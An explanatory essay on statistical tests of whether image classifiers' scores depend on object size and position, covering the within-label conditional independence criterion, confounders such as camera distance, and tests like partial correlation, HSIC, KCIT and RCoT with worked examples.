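# Statistical tests of whether image classifiers depend on object size and position

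## What it means for a classifier to depend on size or position

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each kind of object it has learned to recognise. The score should depend on what the object is, but it may also depend on how much of the picture the object fills and where it lies. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this dependence.

For *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cropped objects out of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and pasted them at chosen sizes and positions onto backgrounds from which they had erased the original object. The network ConvNeXt-Base gave its top score to "goldfish" when a goldfish took up a quarter of the picture, but to "sea lion" when they shrank the fish to about a seventh of the picture. Moving an object had a similar effect. The network classified a tench as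 "tench" in the middle of the picture but as "zucchini" away from the middle.

Examples like these show that an object's size and position can change a classifier's answer, but not whether its scores generally vary with size or position across thousands of ordinary photographs. Answering that requires some definitions and statistics.

### Scores and labels

A score's meaning depends on the task. In single-label classification, each picture has exactly one correct class out of L. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) defines the classifier for this task as returning L numbers that sum to 1. Networks usually compute these numbers with the softmax function, which turns raw outputs z₁ to z_L into exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_L)). In multi-label classification, a picture may contain a person, a dog and a car at once, so the task splits into L separate yes-or-no questions. *EUFCC-340K* (2024),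 which introduces a dataset for labelling museum and archive collections, describes the standard output for this case, in which each class has its own sigmoid, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The sigmoid gives each class a score between 0 and 1 regardless of the other classes. *Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) counts an object as present when its score is above 0.5.

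The result of a size test can depend on whether the classifier outputs softmax or sigmoid scores. Softmax scores always sum to one, so if a goldfish keeps its size while a toy castle beside it doubles, the goldfish score can drop simply because the castle score rose. Sigmoid scores don't have this constraint, although they still come from one shared network.

The label is the correct answer. In the single-label case it is the picture's class, and in the multi-label case it is "present" or "absent" for each class. A single label doesn't fit every picture. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation images and found that 33.3% of them should have several labels. One photograph, originally labelled only "computer mouse", also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and three other ImageNet classes. Before asking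 whether the score depends on the size of "the object" in such a picture, we have to decide which object that is.

### Measuring area and position

The most exact measurements start from a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to an object. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020), the central study of the subject, used masks from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It measured object area as the fraction of the image that the object covers, summed over all instances, and object position as the combined centre of mass of those instances.

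For example, a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, or 307,200 in all, might contain two sheep. One covers 20,000 pixels and is centred 100 pixels from the left edge; the other covers 10,720 pixels and is centred 500 pixels from that edge. The area for "sheep" is 30,720 / 307,200, or 10%. The horizontal position is the average of the two centres weighted by pixels, about 240, where there may be only grass. The centre of mass is a sensible summary of position for a single object but a rather poor one for a scattered flock.

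Many datasets offer only bounding boxes, the smallest upright rectangles that enclose each object. Fatima and colleagues used boxes to score each class for size and centring. The size score is the average of box area divided by image area. The centre score is the average of one minus the distance between box centre and image centre, where distance is the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. Boxes are easy to draw, but they overstate the area of objects with limbs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), who introduced the MS COCO photographs in *Microsoft COCO*, give an example of a tightly fitting box in which most of the pixels lie outside the object. A person with outstretched arms has a much larger box than the same person standing straight, but covers almost the same number of pixels.

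### Dependence, correlation and the label

A feature is any quantity that can be computed for each image, such as object area. Feature X and score S are dependent if knowing X gives you information about S. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, so it can miss other kinds of dependence. Reimers (2023), in *Understanding Deep Learning*, gives an example: if Y is uniform between −1 and 1, then Y determines Y² completely, but the correlation between them is zero. The same can happen with images. Let x be an object's horizontal position, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose the score is 0.9 − 0.4x². The score falls from 0.9 in the centre to 0.5 at either edge, but if objects are equally common at x and −x, the correlation between position and score is zero.

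Correlation can miss a dependence, and it can also falsely indicate one. False positives are the bigger problem for a test of size. Here is an invented set of eight photographs, four of buses and four of computer mice, with the scores that an accurate classifier gives to the class "bus".

| Label | Object area | "Bus" scores of the two images | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 40% | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.95 |
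| bus | 60% | 0.92, 0.98 | 0.95 |
| computer mouse | 5% | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.05 |
| computer mouse | 15% | 0.02, 0.08 | 0.05 |

The correlation between object area and score is 0.93 over all eight images, but zero within each class, buses and mice. The overall correlation is large because photographers show buses larger than mice and the classifier distinguishes the two. Any accurate classifier would produce this correlation, even one that is insensitive to size.

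The label here is a confounder, a third variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. Conditioning on the label controls for this by comparing buses only with buses and mice only with mice. X and S are conditionally independent given the label Y if, among images with the same label, X carries no information about S. In symbols, P(S | X, Y) = P(S | Y), usually abbreviated X ⊥⊥ S | Y.

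Reimers and colleagues found the same problem in a real but tiny network. They trained it to distinguish noisy images of a box from noisy images of a cross, and gave it a single filter so that it could detect only one small pattern. Seven patterns of that size occur in every box and in no cross. All seven correlated almost perfectly with the network's output, with squared correlations of at least 0.978, although the filter matched only one. When they conditioned on the label, only the matched pattern still showed a significant dependence.

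This mistake is harder to avoid in multi-label data. A picture without a bus has a bus area of zero, and a good classifier gives it a low bus score, so area and score will be correlated across the whole dataset. Among pictures without a bus, the area is always zero and position is undefined, so we can learn how the score depends on size or position only from pictures that contain the object.

Conditioning on the label removes only the label as a confounder. Other confounders, such as distance from the camera, still make area and score vary together. A distant bus appears smaller and hazier, and the haze, rather than its size, may lower its score.

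### Deciding from a finite sample

Real scores are noisier than those in the table. Among a few hundred photographs of buses, area and score will show some relation by chance, and a conditional independence test checks whether the relation is too strong to be plausibly explained by chance. The null hypothesis is that area and score are independent among images with the same label. The p-value is the probability of a relation at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. For example, if 3 out of 100 random shuffles of the areas among the bus photographs produce a relation at least that strong, the p-value is about 0.03.

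The researcher rejects independence when the p-value falls below the significance level, which equals the rate of false alarms when the null hypothesis is true. Someone who tests 80 kinds of object at a level of 0.05 should expect four false alarms if size matters for none of them; at 0.001, the expected number is 0.08. Reimers also warns against reading a p-value as a measure of how strong the dependence is. A smaller p-value for buses than for sheep does not mean that the bus score depends more on size.

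Power is the probability that a test detects a dependence of a given strength, and it grows with the number of images. Suppose the true correlation between area and score among pictures of toasters is 0.2. At a significance level of 0.05, a standard correlation test detects it about one time in three with 60 pictures and nearly always with 1,000. A negative result for an object that appears in few images is therefore weak evidence that its score does not depend on its size.

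### Invariance, mirror images and shortcuts

Independence concerns a population of images, while invariance concerns whether the score for one image changes when that image is altered. A classifier is invariant to small shifts if its score stays the same when the picture's contents move slightly. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measure this as the probability that the output stays the same under a random shift. They show that DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge image collection, drastically changes its probability for "golf ball" when the picture moves by a few pixels, even though the ball stays in full view. An earlier paper, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), found similar jumps when an object was enlarged very slightly.

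Jumps like these can average out across photographs. If the golf-ball score rises sharply at one pixel and falls sharply at the next, and does so differently in every photograph, a test across photographs may find no sign that balls on the left score higher than balls on the right. A steady drop towards the edges would not average out in this way. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, report such a drop for CLIP, a family of networks that match pictures with text. When a pot and a chair were both in the centre of the picture, the network gave a high probability to "a pot and a chair". When the pot was moved away from the centre, that probability fell sharply and "a chair" had the highest probability. Since size also affects recognition, they built a second set of pictures in which the object's size stays fixed while its position changes, and the drop persisted.

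Training can push a classifier towards invariance. Chen and colleagues, like many others, randomly flipped training pictures left to right, so that a computer mouse to the right of a keyboard also appeared on its left. After such training, left-right position should have little effect on the score, but full invariance isn't guaranteed, and the flips don't reduce dependence on vertical position.

Some dependence on size is reasonable. Lin and colleagues point out that smaller objects are generally harder to recognise without context, so a classifier that gives a distant boat a lower score than a nearby one is responding to weaker evidence. Other dependence may be a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but relies on a cue that fails when conditions change. Fatima and colleagues give the example of sea lions, which usually appear near water. Models learn to associate the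 two, which harms recognition when the animal appears somewhere unusual. Size could serve as such a cue directly if, for example, a classifier favoured "ladybird" for anything that fills the frame because people photograph ladybirds from close up. Size can also matter indirectly, since a smaller object leaves more background visible. Most objects in ImageNet are large and central, so a network trained on it sees relatively few that are small or off-centre.

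### Why heatmaps do not settle the question

The most common tool for explaining an image classifier is the saliency map, a heatmap that shows how important each pixel is to the classifier's score. Some methods measure importance with the gradient, which is how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Others cover patches of the image and record how much the score changes, or combine gradients with pixel values.

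Saliency maps cannot highlight size or position, because no single pixel contains either one. Area, for example, is a property of all the object's pixels together. A map that highlights a goldfish indicates that the fish's pixels mattered, but not whether the classifier would score a fish half as large just as highly. Reimers and colleagues make the same point about position.

The other obstacle is that each map explains only one decision. Describing the classifier as a whole would require combining maps from many pictures, and Reimers observes that this is hard when the relevant parts lie in a different place each time. Fatima and colleagues print heatmaps next to their fish, but the comparison between a large fish and a small one reveals the effect of size, and the change in the classifier's answer would be just as visible without the maps.

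Other evidence is therefore needed. A causal argument gives the conditions under which dependence between the score and a feature, among images with the same label, implies that the classifier uses the feature. Tests on existing photographs look for this dependence using only the scores, the labels, and the measured areas and positions. Comparisons with mirror images indicate how much apparent dependence there is on left-right position, where there should be little. Experiments that move or resize the object change the property directly, but the resulting pictures may look unlike anything a camera would take.

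## The causal argument for testing dependence within each label

Reimers and colleagues argue that the label is the only confounder of size and score. If they are right, any dependence between the two among pictures with the same label must come from the classifier itself. The reasoning is valid, but the premise is hard to defend for photographs, where other confounders may remain after conditioning on the label.

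### The variables and the arrows

They express the argument as a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of other variables and independent noise. An arrow from A to B means that the equation for B contains A, and A then counts as a cause of B. The model has six variables:

- the label Y, together with the distribution of pictures that have this label
- the training set, a sample of labelled pictures
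- the weights W, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts
- the feature of interest X, such as object area
- all features of the picture that are independent of X, written X̄
- the score S

The equations follow the order of events. Sampling from the label distributions gives the training set. Training turns that set into weights, with some randomness, since the usual training methods don't produce the same weights every time. For a new picture, sampling from the distribution for its label gives X and X̄ together. The network then computes the score in one of two ways:

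S = F(W, X, X̄)  or  S = F(W, X̄)

The graph has an arrow from X to S only if the true equation for S contains X, and the test is meant to determine whether it does.

The arrow can run from the label to the picture even though annotators label pictures that already exist. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, justify this direction with the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the strokes that make up the picture. Similarly, a bus in the street is a cause of the photograph, and the annotator only records that it was there.

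The label influences both X and X̄, so they vary together across the whole dataset. The phrase "independent of X" in the definition of X̄ therefore makes sense only if it means independence among pictures with the same label.

### Why conditioning on the label blocks both paths

The step from dependence to causation relies on a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to this principle, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), if two events are correlated, then either one causes the other, or they have a common cause and are independent once we account for it.

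Reichenbach's example is a touring theatre troupe. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the leading man and the leading lady are each ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. This is because they eat together, and the food is tainted on one night in ten. If we look only at nights with tainted food, or only at nights without it, one actor's illness carries no information about the other's.

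Reimers and colleagues apply the principle to X and S, with statistical dependence in place of correlation. If X and S are dependent, there are three possible explanations. X may cause S, which is what the researcher wants to know. S can't cause X, because the classifier computes the score after the picture exists. That leaves a common cause, and the only one in the graph is the label, which connects X and S by two indirect paths:

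- X ← Y → X̄ → S, through the other features of the picture
- X ← Y → training set → W → S, through training

The path through the other features accounts for the example of the buses and the computer mice. Being a bus makes an object large in photographs and also gives it the windows and wheels that raise its score. The path through training matters less in practice, because a researcher usually tests one finished classifier. Its weights are the same for every picture, so they can't vary with an object's size or position.

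On both paths the arrows point away from Y on either side. The rules for causal graphs imply that such a path carries no dependence once Y is fixed, just as fixing the state of the food removed the link between the two actors. Among pictures with the same label, then, only the direct arrow from X to S can make the two dependent. This gives the criterion:

if X and S are dependent given Y, then X is relevant to S.

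A researcher can apply the criterion without listing the features in X̄, looking inside the network or editing any pictures. Reimers and colleagues consider the last point important for features that are hard to edit. Making a skin lesion less symmetric, for example, means repainting much of it, which also changes its area, average colour and border length, and there are infinitely many ways to do it. The criterion does need a conditional independence test that suits the data.

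### The box and the cross

For most classifiers nobody knows which features they use, so there is nothing to check the criterion against. The small network that distinguishes a box from a cross is an exception. Its pictures have dark pixels with value 0 and light pixels with value 0.9, plus noise between 0 and 0.1 drawn separately for each pixel. The network slides a kernel, a 3 by 2 grid of weights, over the picture, computes a weighted sum at each location and outputs the largest sum plus a constant. The output is positive for a box and negative for a cross. After training on 10,000 pictures, the network classified every test picture correctly, and its six kernel weights show which pattern it had learned to detect.

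Reimers and colleagues computed a feature for each of the seven candidate patterns by sliding the pattern over the picture, counting light pixels as 1 and dark pixels as −1, and taking the largest sum. Since all relations in this example are linear, they tested for dependence with partial correlation, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of the label.

| Pattern | r² with the output | p-value given the label | Matches the kernel |
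|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | yes |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.608 | no |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.980 | no |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.949 | no |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.384 | no |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.422 | no |
| 7 | 0.978 | 0.793 | no |

The p-values clearly distinguish the right pattern from the others, but they come from only one run on one network. At the experiment's significance level of 0.05, six independent tests of irrelevant patterns would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time.

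The example is also unusually favourable, because all boxes are identical except for the noise. Within the class "box", a pattern's value varies only with the noise at its own pixels, and the output varies only with the noise at the pixels under the kernel. Unless these two sets of pixels overlap, only the label connects the pattern to the output, so the graph is correct for these pictures almost by construction.

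### A second common cause

Photographs of buses differ in distance, weather, lens and street, and each of these affects many features at once. Reichenbach's principle allows for more than one common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if two events have two common causes, we should expect them to remain correlated after conditioning on only one. The label is one common cause of object area and score, and the distance of the camera can be another.

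Suppose that 200 photographs all show a bus, 100 taken from nearby and 100 from far away. Most nearby buses look large and most distant ones look small, with exceptions because buses vary in size. The road surface is visible in 20% of the nearby shots and 80% of the distant ones, regardless of how large the bus looks. The network's score is 0.8 if the road is visible and 0.4 if it isn't, whatever the bus looks like.

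| Camera distance | Large buses | Mean score | Small buses | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 80 | 0.48 | 20 | 0.48 |
| far | 20 | 0.72 | 80 | 0.72 |
| all | 100 | 0.528 | 100 | 0.672 |

At a given distance, large and small buses have the same mean score. Over all 200 photographs, small buses score higher, and the correlation between area and score is −0.36, with a p-value of about 0.0000002. Every picture has the same label, so the label can't explain this correlation. Area is relevant to the score by the criterion, but enlarging a bus in the picture without changing the road wouldn't change the score.

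Area and visible road have a common cause, even though they are separate quantities. Calculating one doesn't involve the other, and someone can edit one without changing the other. That is a good reason to leave a direct arrow between them out of the graph, but it doesn't justify leaving out their common cause.

X̄ doesn't include the road either, because it contains only features that are independent of X, and among these photographs the visible road depends on the area. So no variable in the graph represents the one feature that the network uses.

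A more practical defence is that false positives of this kind should be rare, because a photograph has a huge number of features and most have little to do with any particular one. This may be true of many features, but I don't expect it to be true of area, since distance also affects sharpness, haze, the amount of background and the number of other objects in view. Goyal and colleagues write that we usually can't hope to account for all the confounders between a concept and an image.

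### Why a better test cannot solve the problem

In general, no statistical test can distinguish a network that uses size from one that uses the road. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), which concerns discrimination in automated decisions, proves this for a protected attribute such as race, and the proof applies equally to size.

Let A be 1 for large objects and −1 for small ones, with equal probability. Let the label Y also be 1 or −1, and let it agree with A about 88% of the time. Now compare two networks:

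- **Size-adding network.** It measures a cue C, which equals Y plus standard normal noise, and adds the size: S = A + C.
- **Size-blind network.** It measures a single other feature V and returns it unchanged: S = V. For a large object, V comes from a normal distribution with mean 2 in 88% of cases and mean 0 in the rest. For a small object, the mean is −2 in 88% of cases and 0 in the rest. The probability that Y is 1 depends only on V and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−2V)).

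With these numbers, label, size and score have the same joint distribution for both networks. For example, among objects with label 1, the average score is 2 for large objects and 0 for small ones. A test that uses only these three quantities therefore cannot distinguish the two networks, however many pictures it has. Under the within-label criterion, size is relevant for both.

Enlarging a small object in a picture and changing nothing else could distinguish the two networks, because the edit raises the size-adding network's score by 2 and leaves the size-blind network's score unchanged.

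### When the picture influences the label

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a property if its output would have been the same had only that property been different. They prove that if the label causes the input, such a classifier's output in ordinary data must be independent of the property given the label. A dependence within a label then shows that the classifier isn't invariant, which agrees with Reimers and colleagues. But this theorem, too, assumes a causal graph without a hidden common cause like camera distance.

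Their result also depends on the direction of the arrow between the label and the input. For example, when the task is to predict how many readers will find a product review helpful, the text causes the label. In that case, if the label and the property are associated only because of a common cause, the output of an invariant classifier must be independent of the property without conditioning on the label. This condition is generally incompatible with independence within each label, so a researcher who tests the wrong one may flag an invariant classifier.

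Photographs mostly fit the case in which the label causes the picture, but annotators may overlook small objects, and then size influences the label. Among pictures labelled "bus", the small buses would be those that someone noticed, perhaps because they stood out from the background. If the network gives higher scores to buses that stand out, conditioning on the label can create a dependence between size and score instead of removing one, even though the network ignores size.

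### Features that overlap

Even if the graph is right, the test can't always identify which of several related features the network uses. Reimers and colleagues point out that a function of x³ is also a function of x, so there is no fact about which of the two the network "really" uses. The same holds for any two features that we can calculate from each other, such as an object's area and the square root of that area. Dependence on one implies dependence on the other, which is harmless as long as nobody counts the two results as separate findings.

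Some features that seem different are also related in this way. The share of the picture outside the object is one minus the object's area, so no test on photographs can distinguish a network that uses area from one that uses the amount of background. Reichenbach's principle has a corresponding exception. A dart that lands in the inner ring of a board also lands within the outer ring, but neither event causes the other. The encyclopedia concludes that the principle applies only to distinct events, and features calculated from the same pixels often aren't distinct.

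Partial overlap is more common and more misleading. Suppose a network sorts parcels by volume, and a researcher tests whether it uses height. Tall parcels usually have a larger volume, so height will probably test as relevant. One might accept this result, since making a parcel taller and changing nothing else does increase its volume. If the researcher wants to know whether height matters beyond volume, a better feature is the residual

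h − E(h | v),

the height minus the average height of parcels with the same volume. If parcels of 20 litres are 30 cm tall on average, a 20-litre parcel of 36 cm gets the value 6. If the relation between height and volume differs from class to class, the average should come from parcels with the same label.

The residual is only a partial remedy because, although its average is zero at every volume, its spread may still grow with volume, and a sensitive test can detect that. Conditioning on volume as well as on the label avoids this problem. Either method could also account for camera distance if someone had recorded it for each photograph. Both methods remove only the confounders that the researcher has thought of and measured.

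### When a feature matters but the test finds nothing

Dependence within a label implies that a property is relevant to the classifier, but a relevant property can still be independent of the classifier's output. To rule this out, causal modellers assume faithfulness, which says that variables are independent only when the structure of the causal graph requires it. This assumption fails when effects cancel each other.

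In the bus photographs, suppose the network adds 0.144 to the score of every large bus, on top of its response to the road. The mean score of large buses rises from 0.528 to 0.672, the same as the mean for small buses. The correlation between area and score is then zero, even though the network uses area. A test for general dependence could still detect a difference, because large buses score 0.544 or 0.944, while small ones score 0.4 or 0.8.

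An interaction between two features can completely hide the effect of one of them when it is tested alone. For example, a network might give 0.9 to large objects on the left and small objects on the right, and 0.5 to all others. If each size is equally common on both sides, large and small objects each score 0.9 half the time and 0.5 half the time. Area then carries no information about the score by itself, so no test of area alone can detect that the network uses it. I expect exact cancellation to be rare in trained networks, but approximate cancellation is enough to make an effect hard to detect in a few hundred pictures.

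### A weaker reading of a positive result

In 2022, two of the three researchers behind the original argument co-wrote a paper that interprets the method more cautiously. In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues write that the method can't detect whether changing a feature would change the prediction. They argue that it can determine whether information flows between the feature and the prediction, meaning whether the network uses any information that the feature contains.

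This reading still holds in the camera-distance example, because the area of the bus carries information about distance, the visible road carries some of the same information, and the network uses the road. But the claim is much weaker. Penzel and colleagues note that conditional mutual information, the standard measure of shared information, is above zero exactly when two variables are conditionally dependent, so saying "there is information flow" comes close to restating the test result.

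*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" that researchers tend to confuse. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it while holding all other inputs fixed never changes the prediction. It is statistically irrelevant if it is independent of the outcome, either on its own or given other variables. The paper gives counterexamples in which these notions disagree, for instance because features depend on one another. The within-label criterion tests for a statistical relation, whereas "the classifier uses size" sounds like a functional claim. That claim is somewhat vague for size, because the network's inputs are pixels and an object's area can't change while every pixel stays fixed.

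In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) found a similar mix-up in work on Shapley values, which explain a prediction by dividing it among the input features. They attribute it to confusing probabilities given that a feature *has* a certain value with probabilities given that someone *sets* it to that value.

How much the difference matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether distant buses will get lower scores in a new set of street photographs can use the dependence directly, whether the network responds to the bus or the road, as long as distance, area and background are related in the same way in the new photographs. But anyone who plans to crop the pictures around each bus needs to know which one the network responds to, because cropping makes the bus larger and removes the road.

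### Concept vectors and generated pictures

Two other methods also test whether a classifier as a whole uses a feature. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer of the network. The direction perpendicular to the boundary represents the concept. The concept score for zebras, for example, is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's "zebra" output. They usually repeat the procedure 500 times with new random pictures and check whether the average score differs from one half. Unlike the within-label test, this method requires access to the network's activations. It can also give a high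 score to a concept that the network ignores but that is correlated with the label. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the network's answer, but the concept score for colour was 1.0, the maximum. A within-label test should correctly find no dependence on colour here, because colour and output are related only through the label.

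Goyal and colleagues propose to measure a concept's effect by intervention, as the average score when the concept is present minus the average score when it is absent, with everything else unchanged. For the bars they could recolour each picture, but for photographs they train a generative model to produce pairs that differ only in the concept. This would expose a network that responds only to the road, provided that the model can enlarge a bus without also hiding the road. But a generative model is trained on the same kind of photographs and may pick up the same associations. Goyal and colleagues warn, for example, that a model meant to produce bicycles may add cars as well. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, also intervene. Their causal model allows the properties of a picture to influence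 one another or to be spuriously correlated. They use an image-editing model to change one property of a real picture step by step, and measure how much the score changes. This gives an effect size for an individual picture, whereas the 2020 test gives only a yes or no for the classifier as a whole. A person can also inspect the edited pictures to check whether anything else changed.

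## How the conditional independence tests work

Several tests apply the within-label criterion. Each computes a statistic that tends to grow with the dependence and compares it with the values that chance would produce. The choice of statistic determines which kinds of dependence a test can detect, and the comparison determines how often it reports dependence that doesn't exist.

### Subtracting label means and shuffling

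The simplest test uses partial correlation. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, a study of classifiers for skin lesions, compute it by subtracting from every value the mean for its label:

X′ = X − E(X | Y),  S′ = S − E(S | Y)

They then square the correlation between X′ and S′, which gives the share of the remaining variance in the score that a linear fit on the feature explains. Here is an invented sample of ten pictures, with scores for the class "bus".

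| Label | Area | Score | Area minus label mean | Score minus label mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 20% | 0.84 | −20 | −0.04 |
| bus | 30% | 0.88 | −10 | 0 |
| bus | 40% | 0.86 | 0 | −0.02 |
| bus | 50% | 0.90 | 10 | 0.02 |
| bus | 60% | 0.92 | 20 | 0.04 |
| mouse | 4% | 0.06 | −2 | 0 |
| mouse | 5% | 0.10 | −1 | 0.04 |
| mouse | 6% | 0.04 | 0 | −0.02 |
| mouse | 7% | 0.02 | 1 | −0.04 |
| mouse | 8% | 0.08 | 2 | 0.02 |

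The correlation between area and score is 0.88 over all ten pictures, mostly because of the label. For the partial correlation, we multiply the last two columns row by row and add the products, which gives 1.76. The squares of the two columns add up to 1,010 and 0.008, so the partial correlation is 1.76 / √(1,010 × 0.008) = 0.62.

To find out how easily chance produces such a value, we shuffle the five bus scores among the buses and the five mouse scores among the mice, and recompute the correlation. Five scores have 120 possible orders, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations. In 920 of them the correlation is at least as far from zero as 0.62, so the p-value is 920 / 14,400, or 0.064. Larger samples have too many orders to list, so researchers typically draw about 1,000 random shuffles.

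Shuffling scores within each label guarantees that the false alarm rate can't exceed the significance level, whatever the sample size, the distribution of the data or the test statistic. This is because, if area and score are independent among buses, every assignment of the bus scores to the bus pictures is equally likely.

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues describe shuffling all values across labels, which doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose areas and scores are independent within each label, but both vary ten times as much for buses as for mice. The standard deviation of the areas might be 20 percentage points for buses and 2 for mice, and that of the scores 0.2 and 0.02. With equal numbers of buses and mice, shuffling mixes large deviations with small ones and understates the chance variation of the correlation by a factor of 1.4. In a large sample, a test at the 0.01 level would then give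 a false positive nearly 7% of the time.

Partial correlation, like ordinary correlation, can miss curved relations. It can also miss effects that have opposite signs for different labels, because they can cancel out. For example, a larger bus may look more clearly like a bus, which raises its "bus" score, while a larger mouse may look more clearly like a mouse, which lowers its "bus" score. Testing each label separately prevents this cancellation but leaves fewer pictures per test. With only five pictures per label, even a perfect correlation has a p-value of 2/120, or 0.017.

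### Kernel tests

Kernel tests can detect curved relations. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width σ determines what counts as distant.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares similarities in area with similarities in score. For m pictures with the same label, let K be the m by m table of similarities in area, and L the corresponding table for the scores. Then

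HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (m − 1)²,

where H has 1 − 1/m on its diagonal and −1/m everywhere else. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. HSIC is large when pairs of pictures with similar areas also tend to have similar scores. It can also detect a score that peaks in the middle of the picture, because central objects then have similar scores to one another. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

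With finite data, the result depends on σ. If σ is tiny, every picture resembles only itself and the tables contain almost no information. If σ is much larger than the differences in the data, the kernel is approximately 1 − (a − b)² / 2σ², and HSIC becomes proportional to the squared covariance, so it again detects only straight-line relations. Penzel and colleagues set σ to the median distance between pairs of values. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues limit HSIC to 1,000 random pictures because the tables grow with the square of the sample size. They compensate with a wider kernel, whose variance σ² is ten times the mean distance. For scores that differ by 0.1 on average, σ is 1, the entire range of possible scores. A kernel this wide mostly detects changes in the average score and is poor at detecting changes in the spread of scores.

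To condition on the label, a test has to combine the results from different labels. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, give a formula for the kernel conditional independence test (KCIT) that makes this step explicit. For a label with few values it becomes

KCI = Σ p(y) p(y′) k(y, y′) ⟨C(y), C(y′)⟩,

where the sum runs over all pairs of labels. Here p(y) is the share of pictures with label y, and C(y) is the covariance between kernel-transformed area and score within that label. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two labels show similar dependence and negative when they show opposite dependence. If the label kernel k(y, y′) is 1 for identical labels and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the sum of p(y)² × HSIC(y). Opposite effects then can't cancel, but rare labels have little weight. A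 class that makes up 10% of the pictures has a weight of 0.01, against 0.81 for the rest, so noise from the common label can hide an effect in the rare one.

Ordinary HSIC, calculated from X′ and S′, can detect dependence even when the classifier is insensitive to size. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, give an example of two quantities that are independent given a third, Z, but both vary more when Z is far from zero. Subtracting the means leaves residuals that are uncorrelated but still dependent, because a large residual in one makes a large residual in the other more likely. The same happens with the buses and mice with different spreads, where a large deviation in area indicates a bus, and hence probably a large deviation in score. With enough images, HSIC with shuffling across labels would almost certainly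 detect this dependence. Penzel and colleagues instead use a conditional version of HSIC and shuffle within labels, which preserves the difference in spread in every shuffle.

### Random Fourier features

KCIT works with tables that have a row and a column for every picture, and its running time grows with the cube of the sample size, so twice as many pictures take eight times as long. Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang (2017), in *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery*, developed an approximation called the randomized conditional correlation test (RCoT). It has four steps:

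1. Turn each value v into random Fourier features, √2 cos(wv + b), with random frequencies w and phases b. For any two values, the average product of their features approximates the Gaussian kernel. RCoT uses five features for X, five for S and 25 for the conditioning variable.
2. Predict each feature of X and S from the 25 conditioning features by linear regression, and keep the residuals.
3. Compute the 25 covariances between the residuals for X and those for S, add up their squares and multiply by the number of pictures.
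4. Compare the result with its approximate distribution under independence, a weighted sum of squared normal variables.

RCoT's running time grows only in proportion to the sample size. In experiments by Strobl and colleagues, RCoT handled a million samples in a little over six seconds, while KCIT ran out of memory at 5,000.

RCoT averages the dependence over the conditioning variable, which corresponds to setting k(y, y′) to 1 for all pairs of labels, so opposite effects can cancel. Strobl and colleagues construct an example with three yes-or-no variables, where the conditioning variable splits the data into two groups. In the group with 20% of the data, the probability that X and S are both 0 is 0.05 higher than under independence. In the group with the other 80%, it is 0.0125 lower. Since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.8 × 0.0125, the two differences cancel in the average. Strobl and colleagues consider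 such cases rather contrived, and exact cancellation does require a coincidence. Partial cancellation also reduces the test's power, and it would occur if a classifier's "bus" score rose with the size of buses and fell with the size of other objects.

If the label has few values, the regression in RCoT's second step subtracts the mean for each label. But 25 features and a constant can generally reproduce the means of at most 26 labels, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, part of the difference between classes would remain in the residuals and could cause false alarms.

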